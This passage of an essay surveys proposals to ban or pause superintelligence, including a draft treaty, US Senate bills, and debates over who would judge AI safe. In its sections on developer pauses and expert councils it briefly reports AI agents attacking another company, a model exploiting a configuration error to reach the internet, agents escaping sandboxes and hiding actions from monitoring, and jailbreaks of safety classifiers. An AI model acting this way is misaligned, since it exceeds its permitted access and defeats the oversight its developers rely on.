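Because the conditions are only necessary ones for lifting the prohibition, people with quite different aims could sign the statement. Bengio described what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he expects the prohibition to end one day. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody could meet the safety condition, and he has in effect signed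 a permanent ban. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security official, wrote that such a technology must not be "unleashed" until developers and their funders know that it cannot escape human control. His version would let developers and funders settle a question that the statement leaves to scientists in general. "Unleashed" might also refer only to release, whereas the statement forbids development.

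### A draft treaty with thresholds

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice, and they wrote the full text of an example treaty. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

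Their treaty would stop development well short of superintelligence. It measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a computer performs, and sorts them into three bands:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The upper limit is low enough to rule out training new models on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by the paper's estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. People could go on using existing models like these. States in the coalition would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. To check compliance, they would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia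 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues set the limits so low because they want progress to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, which might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. The limits are also low because nobody knows how much training would make a system dangerous. An overly strict limit would block some useful products, but they think an overly loose one could be catastrophic.

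The paper describes the condition for relaxing these limits in several ways. According to the abstract, the halt should last until AI development can proceed without the risks it lists, which are extinction caused by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's), geopolitical instability and misuse. According to the introduction, it should last until people have developed and implemented "proper mitigation efforts", which might take decades. A later passage says it should last as long as it takes "to solve critical alignment challenges".

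These conditions differ. If researchers learned how to make a superintelligence do exactly what its owner wants, they would have solved much of the alignment problem, and the halt could end under the narrowest wording. But a dictator could own such a machine, so the risks of misuse and instability would remain and the condition stated in the abstract would not be met. Scher and colleagues argue mainly from misalignment and treat protection against the other dangers as an extra benefit of a halt, which suggests that the narrow condition is closer to their reasoning. A government that joined because it feared a rival's obedient superintelligence would probably insist on the broader condition.

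An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions. The thresholds could change after the treaty took effect. The proposal keeps the number of governments needed to modify the treaty small so that they can respond quickly, but this would also let the two governments loosen the limits quickly.

The treaty also does not include the statement's requirement of strong public support. Scher and colleagues present the treaty as a way to carry out the statement's prohibition, but their account of when the halt may end concerns only risk.

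A fixed threshold becomes more permissive as algorithms improve, because developers can get more capability from the same amount of computing. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP several years from now could be far more capable than one trained with that much today. The research restrictions are meant to slow this improvement. Without them, the Council would have to keep lowering the limits to keep the ban as strict as it was at first.

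### PauseAI, Stop AI and Anthony Aguirre

PauseAI, an advocacy group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Stop AI, an American protest group whose members have blockaded OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its activists argue that nobody could prove in advance that such a system would stay safe forever.

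If Stop AI is right that such a proof is impossible, the two demands differ little in practice, because a pause that waited for one would never end. If good evidence of safety did appear, PauseAI would have to accept that its safety condition had been met, while a permanent ban would stay in force until governments repealed it. Stop AI's case for a permanent ban still depends on what people can prove. A campaigner who thought creating a superior being was wrong in itself could support the ban even if safety were proven.

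Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, has personally taken a firmer position than the statement. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* he argued for blocking AI that is at once autonomous, general and more capable than people. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) he called recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs its successor, "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The statement forbids superintelligence itself rather than this method of building AI. A company could use the method for years before it had a superintelligence, so a ban on the method would stop the company much earlier.

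### A moratorium on data centres

Sanders's data-centre bill, S. 4214, quotes the superintelligence statement among its findings, but its own ban is much more concrete. It would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts and the kind of equipment AI uses, such as liquid cooling or racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each.

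A company could comply with the moratorium and still train better models in the data centres it already had. The bill would limit the growth of the industry's computing power without banning any kind of AI.

The halt would last until Congress enacted one or more laws that "ensure" a long list of outcomes. The federal government would have to review AI products before release to ensure that they were "safe and effective", the phrase American law uses for new drugs. Workers would have to receive a share of the economic gains, and policies would have to be in place to prevent job losses from AI. Future data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities would have the power to reject them.

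The bill's findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, yet most of the conditions for lifting the moratorium concern wages, bills and pollution. The moratorium would continue even if Congress set up an excellent safety regime but left out the required rules on union labour. These conditions reflect the bill's grounds, which include job losses and surveillance as well as extinction, but someone who cared only about extinction would be supporting a halt that could outlast their reason for it.

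S. 4214 makes it unusually clear that only Congress, normally with the president's signature, could decide that its conditions had been met. Meeting the listed conditions would not by itself end the moratorium, because one of the new laws must also contain a provision that "expressly terminates" it. A developer therefore could not argue in court that various existing laws, taken together, already met the conditions. The energy secretary would submit quarterly reports to Congress and could inspect sites, but could not lift the moratorium.

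Under another clause, the commerce secretary would have to block exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The export ban would begin on the day of enactment, before the United States itself had passed the listed laws. Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

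### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September Sanders went further and called for an outright ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to do so. The bill he wrote with Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate it.

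The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the pause in the House version, which generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The department's secretary would adjust that figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a flaw, although the sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

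The bill's computing threshold is ten times as high as the one in the MIRI researchers' treaty. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall between the two, so the treaty would forbid training models on that scale, while they would not count as advanced under the bill's computing test.

The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has established the required safety rules. This condition depends on an institution, as did the one in the moratorium Heyns proposed for autonomous weapons, which would have lasted until states agreed on a framework. It does not require scientists to conclude that advanced AI is safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that, after the pause, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

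This condition is easier to check than scientific consensus, but also easier for a government to manipulate. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and having the secretary adopt weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty, and large government departments nearly always have vacancies. Congress would have some influence through the budget and Senate confirmations, but the president's own department would in effect decide whether the condition had been met.

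The permanent ban has no condition for lifting it. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence among the forbidden acts. People who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this penalty with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* bases its case for the bill almost entirely on risk, citing AI agents that broke into other companies' systems and the danger of new bioweapons. It also says that the bill holds the leading laboratories to their word, and quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Those promises support the temporary pause better than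 the permanent ban, because none of the companies had promised never to build superintelligence. OpenAI, for instance, had promised to halt further development unless safeguards were in place.

Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the bill and was speaking for himself, made a similarly limited case. He told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a reason to start a ban now but not necessarily to make it permanent.

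Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Senate sent its bill to the commerce committee, and the House sent its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Tom's Guide reported in November that the legislation was still in committee. Any bill, including S. 4214, that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

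### Narrower bans

Casar is already considering a smaller bill for the next Congress. He told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority and might attract some Republicans, according to the American libertarian magazine Reason. He spoke of not letting self-improvement continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation". That wording would make the bill a conditional moratorium, though with a very loose condition. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has also proposed a temporary ban on self-improving AI.

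Both ideas depend on what counts as self-improvement. According to CityNews, some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban that used the broad meaning would stop this ordinary practice across the industry. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 uses the narrow meaning. It distinguishes AI R&D automation, the growing delegation of research to AI, from recursive self-improvement, in which no human intervention is needed. A ban that used the narrow meaning might not affect any laboratory yet, since people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

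Alex Sobel's British bill defines superintelligence only by whether a system could disempower state authorities. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a system can qualify by meeting either a similar test or a test of cognitive ability. An AI system that outperformed every scientist but could not disempower state authorities would therefore count as superintelligence under the Sanders and Casar bill but not under Sobel's.

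### The demands side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main texts. The last column shows what would hold if a demand took effect and nobody decided anything further.

| Demand | What it forbids | Ground | Condition for ending it | Judge | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | None, but at least six months must pass | Each laboratory | Training may resume after six months |
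| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Economic harm, lost freedoms, security risks, extinction | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support; both necessary, not sufficient | None named | Prohibition continues |
| MIRI researchers' draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Mainly extinction through misaligned AI | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Executive Council led by the US and China | Halt continues |
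| S. 4214, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Lost jobs, inequality, surveillance, extinction | Laws on product safety, workers and data centres, with a clause ending the moratorium | Congress | No construction; existing sites keep running |
| S. 5493 / H.R. 10538, pause | Training or modifying advanced AI; deploying unreleased systems | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioweapons | New department fully staffed, with safety rules in place | In effect, the new department | Pause continues |
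| S. 5493 / H.R. 10538, ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | Loss of control, extinction | None | None for lifting; the department would enforce the ban | Prohibition continues |

### Why a permanent ban becomes a dispute about definitions

Under a permanent ban, a company cannot make its product legal by paying for safety research until it meets a condition. Short of getting the law repealed, it can only argue that its system does not belong to the banned class. The definition alone therefore determines what is legal, whereas a moratorium also has a lifting condition. Mistakes in the definition also last longer, because an overbroad moratorium stops applying when it ends, while an overbroad permanent ban stays overbroad until somebody amends it.

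The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. In early September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Many people define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower level of ability, in a similar way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the plan, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the definition arguably covered a product that was already being released to customers.

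The sponsors had raised the threshold by the time they introduced the bill. According to their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the new threshold is AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

Because of the "or" in this definition, it covers any system that is either cleverer than people or dangerous to them. A machine that surpassed humans in most fields would be illegal even if it obeyed every order and never resisted being switched off. Sanders justified the plan as a ban on "systems that humanity cannot fully control", but the text covers more than that reason supports. The sponsors could defend the wider ban by arguing that nobody can tell beforehand whether such a machine would remain obedient, but that would again be an argument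 from present ignorance, and it would support a moratorium at least as well.

The sharpest dispute is over the bill's clause on precursors. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that the legislation outlaws systems for what they might do. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples, the first of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six.

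Schlangen argues that today's models already fit. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in their announcement that models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list, and that they "can automate research to build smarter AI". If he is right, the permanent ban would apply to leading companies' current products as soon as it became law. The pause would then matter much less for those products, because its end would not make them legal.

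There is independent evidence for part of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in research. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A drafter might settle this with a definition like the one in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy speaks of "dramatically accelerated progress" when capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation,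 thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. Even a numerical threshold therefore leaves room for disagreement, though much less than "greatly" does.

Schlangen thinks that "automate" is simpler and needs no such adverb, but it seems less simple than that. The clause refers to automating the *process* of AI research, and a court would have to decide whether this means the whole process or some of its steps. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by CityNews, Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's research and development under human supervision. Claude does not meet the clause if it means the whole process, but models met it years ago if a few steps are enough. A defendant facing 20 years in prison would argue that it means the whole process, and a prosecutor could respond by citing the sponsors' own description of what current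 models can do.

The sponsors' statements suggest that they would accept some of Schlangen's charge. When Casar announced the bill, he said it would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Asked in November how a ban on self-improvement would work, he pointed to this legislation. He therefore appears to want the precursor clause to affect systems that exist or soon will. His phrase "instead of humans" also suggests a narrower target than "greatly accelerate", since AI can greatly accelerate research that people still do. If he meant only AI that replaces researchers, the bill's wording goes further than he intended.

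The bill also offers companies a remedy, which is to remove dangerous capabilities under the department's supervision. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a company to modify a system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperative. A model that lost its precursor traits would presumably become lawful again under the permanent ban. This weakens the claim that the bill simply criminalises today's AI, but it may not help much with the first trait on the list. The same skills in programming and running experiments make a model useful for AI research and for other work, so engineers may not be able to remove its ability to do AI research without making it worse at the other work.

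A developer could break a ban on building AI with certain abilities without knowing it, because developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The MIRI researchers' treaty avoids this problem by limiting the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can calculate before starting. But this is only a rough guide to danger. Some models above the limit would be harmless, and a clever new method might produce a dangerous one below it.

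The precursor clause deals with the problem by forbidding early signs of superintelligence, but applying the words "could lead to" beyond the six listed traits requires predicting which abilities bring superintelligence closer. Scientists disagree about that, as they do about whether superintelligence would be safe. Officials and courts would have to take a side every time they decided whether the permanent ban covered a new model.

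## Who would judge that superintelligence is safe

A law based on the superintelligence statement would have to specify what evidence would satisfy the statement's scientific condition and who would assess that evidence, since the statement leaves both open. These choices are separate, because a government could demand rigorous evidence but let the developer assess it, or appoint an independent judge who had little evidence except opinions.

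### What evidence would count

The most demanding standard is *formal proof*, a mathematical demonstration that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Engineers have produced such proofs for small, carefully written programs, including the core of an operating system. AI models are much harder to verify because a neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, not written by an engineer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper about how a treaty limiting AI might end, describes an attempt by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to overcome this difficulty. Researchers would extract the algorithm that a network has learned and then check it using *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets stated requirements. A short program can check such a proof, so the judge would not have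 to trust the developer.

Nobody can prove anything about a network that does not exist yet, but a government could write the specification in advance and forbid anyone to run a system without a proof that it meets the specification. The specification would be hard to write. A proof might establish that a program never opens a network connection, but "does not harm people" has no agreed mathematical form. A system could also meet the whole specification and still do something terrible that the people who wrote it had not considered. Finke adds that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as unachievable.

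A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers break a broad claim into smaller ones and back each with tests, measurements or reasoning, so that critics can challenge the argument step by step. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that safety cases may be becoming less informative. A good one used to show that its writers understood the system, but developers are now under pressure to release quickly, and AI can produce a coherent argument that no human has thought through. Barrett and colleagues would therefore require the decision-maker to show that they can explain the case, use it to reason and predict, challenge it and revise it. The paper works through the method for an invented robotics company but does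 not try the tests on real decision-makers.

A safety case for a system that nobody has built would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems. Barrett and colleagues also applied their method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence. They found that direct measurements give way to structural and theoretical arguments as uncertainty grows. Such a case could reveal which assumptions safety depends on, but it could not show that they would hold for a machine far more capable than any tested so far. Even a failed attempt might be useful, because discovering that nobody can understand a very advanced AI would give an official a good reason to refuse permission.

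A *risk ceiling* is an upper limit on the estimated chance of disaster. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from late 2025, Tegmark gave the example of nuclear reactors. He said that builders must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before they may start construction. (In the United States, the regulator uses this figure as a goal, but it is not written into statute.) Engineers can attempt the calculation because they know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, and which combinations of failures would melt the core.

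Nobody has failure rates for superintelligences, so any estimate of their risk expresses somebody's degree of belief. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, another transcript of the debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if AI stays unregulated. His opponent Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. The two estimates are for slightly different events, and Ball later wrote that he had made up his number on the spot because he thinks the concept unserious. Tegmark cited a calculation in which he and three students modelled a popular plan for controlling superintelligence and found that it failed 92 per cent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. But a different model could give a very different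 answer, and there are no real cases to check either against.

A ceiling on risk is still useful because it makes a government state openly how much it will accept, which is a political decision that scientists cannot make for it.

The statement's own standard is agreement among experts, which can exist before a system does. A government can learn from it how well-informed people judge the proofs, safety cases and estimates, but it adds no further evidence about the machine. Scientists could still agree if the existing evidence were thin, but their agreement would mean little. The advantage of this standard is that a company would find it harder to manufacture a consensus across a whole field than to produce one favourable test result.

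### Developers as judges of their own systems

At present, AI companies mostly judge for themselves whether their systems are safe. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

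Under its old policy, Anthropic judged its own safeguards, but the decision at least depended on safety. Under the new one, it could find its safeguards inadequate and carry on because a rival was close behind. A reasonable defence is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But that is an argument for a rule that binds every company, and it suggests that a developer in a race can't be relied on to enforce a lifting condition against itself.

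On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in its own safety framework, in its forthcoming model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, so OpenAI delayed the model. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

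OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded after its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Meanwhile, it wrote stricter rules for isolating its models from the internet and monitoring them. One rule is a small-scale conditional halt, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, citing its new safety and security requirements.

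OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

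These pauses count in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI gave up time and computing power for them, and the second one uncovered weaknesses. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had reported vulnerabilities they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

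The standard was also less demanding than the one in the superintelligence statement. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That may be a sensible threshold for resuming work on today's models, but meeting it is little evidence that anyone could contain a superintelligence.

Ball trusts the companies more than Tegmark does. He doubts that any leading laboratory would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government, and thinks the laboratory would probably call the government instead. Tegmark agreed that no company would knowingly release such a model, but worried that a company might not know, so an honest developer could still be a poor judge. But developers know their systems better than anyone else does, and they already publish conditions that a model must meet before release.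 Finke encourages them to use their knowledge to work out which conditions would be *sufficient*, so that a treaty could adopt them.

### A national agency on the model of drug licensing

Tegmark would take the decision away from the companies and give it to an agency like the FDA. A developer would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that a system's harms were small enough to accept. The agency would sort systems into classes, as regulators do with drugs, with very light requirements for translation software and much heavier ones for an AI expert at designing DNA.

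The company would have to show that a superintelligence would not kill people, so politicians would no longer have to explain how it might. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. He expects that nobody could yet make such a case for a superintelligence, and he would not mind waiting 20 years for one.

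Tegmark also said that the law would not need to define superintelligence. This avoids the disputes over definitions that the Sanders and Casar bill faces, but it changes what he is asking for. Ball replied that Tegmark now wanted a licensing regime instead of a ban.

Tegmark's main example supports him better than he realised, because it shows a sceptical reviewer protecting the public even when approval was the default. He said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The true figure is about 10,000 children worldwide, and very few of them were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Under the 1938 statute, an application was approved automatically after sixty days unless the FDA acted, so she had to keep sending it back as incomplete.

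Ball objects that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. The aviation authority checks many specific claims, for example that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than making a manufacturer prove that its plane will never crash. Engineers developed those standards through long experience, and Ball thinks that standards written without experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. He doubts that anyone knows which specific claims would show that a system that can do almost anything is safe. Ball said he would still support tests if Tegmark could turn his worries into ones that a model could pass, and that the laboratories would probably run them without a law.

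He also thinks an agency preserves its founders' assumptions. In his view, the FDA still relies on large trials that measure average effects, although researchers now know that one patient's cancer can differ greatly from another's. An AI agency might likewise keep testing for the dangers people worried about when it opened.

Tegmark accepted that learning from accidents had worked for cars, which came before seat belts and speed limits. He argued that it fails when a single mistake with a technology is too many, and compared superintelligence to hydrogen bombs. Ball had already conceded that the courts cannot deal with the largest disasters, because the damages would exceed the company's assets. The two therefore disagree more about whether superintelligence could end civilisation than about what to do with a technology that could.

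A national agency can also judge only for its own country. If Britain refused permission and another country granted it, people in Britain would still face the risk.

### Finke's seven kinds of condition

In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke asks what a treaty should require before it relaxes its limits. He assumes that the treaty caps the computing power used in training, as the MIRI researchers' draft does, and that NATO's members and China have signed it. He also assumes that some country outside the treaty can still develop frontier AI, though less well, and that the signatories have no technical means of switching off one another's AI facilities, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

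He assesses each possible condition by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that it has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much control governments keep over their own decisions, including the ability to withdraw if they change their minds. *Precedent* is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. Assuming governments take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s, he ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

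| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
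| Conditions to be written later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgements. A treaty with no condition still gets a medium grade for accuracy because all its parties could agree to end it, presumably after the danger had fallen. A time limit is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety, and companies that expected it to expire could spend the last months preparing to race ahead.

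Several years without incidents involving restricted AI would not show that unrestricted AI was safe, and if lifting the treaty's limits depended on such a record, someone who wanted to keep them could cause incidents on purpose. Requiring a global project before the limits were lifted would end the race between companies, but if a particular country had to join, it could keep the limits in force by staying out.

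Only "progress in preparedness" gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke uses the phrase to mean both technical safety research and society's readiness for effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. It is also the condition that most needs a judge, because people can count years or incidents but have to assess progress. The earlier arms and environmental agreements that Finke surveyed offer little help, because none sets out a test for deciding that its purpose has been achieved.

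### Why governments might reject an expert council

The obvious way to assess preparedness is to appoint a council of experts in AI safety and relax the limits when it approves. Finke considers asking the council to predict the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction over, say, 25 years, both with the treaty and without it. The treaty could end once lifting it would make little difference. (His text has the treaty ending if the risk is substantially lower *with* it, which must be a slip.)

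He expects governments to dislike this. A government worried mainly about mass unemployment might disagree with a council worried mainly about rogue AI. Governments might also be more or less cautious than the council, even if everyone accepted the same estimates. They would see the council's verdict as a limit on their sovereignty and might refuse to sign the treaty, so the council could fail as a judge even if its science were correct.

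A treaty could ask the council narrower questions. Finke suggests a list of unsolved problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe development. One candidate is to give a complete account of the concepts a model uses internally, which would let researchers explain its outputs. Another is to make models resist attempts to extract harmful information.

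He illustrates the last of these with a 2025 test of "constitutional classifiers", filters Anthropic designed to block dangerous answers. Over about 3,000 hours, many testers got harmful answers to some of ten forbidden tasks, but none got them for all ten. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded at all ten within five days. A council that had seen only the first result might have approved too soon. Finke does not recommend any of these tests in particular and says none would be enough by itself.

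### One hundred experts and a ceiling of 1 per cent

Even a council that asked experts a clear question would need a rule for combining their answers. Suppose a treaty lets development resume if the risk of human extinction is below 1 per cent, and the council polls 100 experts. Seventy put the risk at 0.5 per cent, twenty at 5 per cent and ten at 40 per cent. These numbers are imaginary, but a split like this would not be surprising, given how far apart Tegmark and Ball are.

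The median, the middle estimate when all are ranked, is 0.5 per cent, so development may resume. The mean is (70 × 0.5 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 40) ÷ 100 = 5.35 per cent, more than five times the ceiling, so the halt continues. The halt also continues if the rule requires 90 per cent of the experts to give estimates below the ceiling, because only 70 per cent do. If the rule required two-thirds, development could resume.

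All four rules use the same opinions and the same ceiling, so whoever chooses the rule effectively decides the verdict. If governments chose the rule after the poll, each would argue for the one that produced the verdict it wanted.

Each rule has a defect. The median ignores how worried the minority is. If 49 of 100 experts were certain of extinction and the other 51 put the risk at 0.5 per cent, the median would still pass. The mean reflects the minority's worry, but it invites exaggeration. A single expert who claimed to be certain of disaster would raise the mean of 100 estimates to at least 1 per cent, and so could block development alone. Under the 90 per cent rule, blocking development takes eleven experts.

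When the estimates are averaged, the twenty experts in the middle are also an obstacle, because they alone add a full percentage point to the mean. Even if all ten pessimists put the risk at zero, the mean would fall only to 1.35 per cent.

The mean is defensible if the aim is to limit expected deaths and there is no reason to trust some experts more than others. An average risk of 5.35 per cent of losing about eight billion people amounts to more than 400 million expected deaths. But the statement calls for a broad consensus, which is closer to the 90 per cent rule. Few people would call it a consensus if one expert in ten saw a 40 per cent chance of extinction.

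### The UN panel and the treaty parties

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, could report on what scientists think. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on non-military AI. Their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel could not end a moratorium under its present terms.

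This limit would suit the superintelligence statement quite well. Scientific consensus would not end the prohibition by itself, so a panel could report that a consensus existed and leave governments to decide whether to act on it. The panel would still need a rule for recognising a consensus, and a larger mandate, since military laboratories could also build a superintelligence.

The parties to a treaty have authority that scientists lack, and voters can hold some of them to account. But they would also gain most from a verdict that suited them. A government whose companies were ahead might want the halt to end, and one whose companies were behind might want it to continue until they caught up. The small council of governments in the MIRI researchers' draft might strike a bargain that had little to do with safety.

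Finke divides the work between experts and governments. He recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would need to approve these conditions, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the treaty by two years or terminate it. Where unanimity seems unlikely, he would let an agreed subset of the parties approve the conditions.

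Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they knew what to restrict. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order, so that the limits on AI would apply from the first day and only the conditions for relaxing them would be decided later.

He would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. If no such outsider existed, he would leave the clause out.

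The plan is realistic about how little anyone can specify now, but it weakens the prohibition considerably. Unlike the statement's halt, Finke's treaty appears to lapse after five years if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension, and development would then be legal again. A government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposal and wait. A drafter could avoid this by keeping the limits in force until the parties accepted conditions, but governments that feared being bound indefinitely might then refuse to sign.

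### Testing a system that nobody may build

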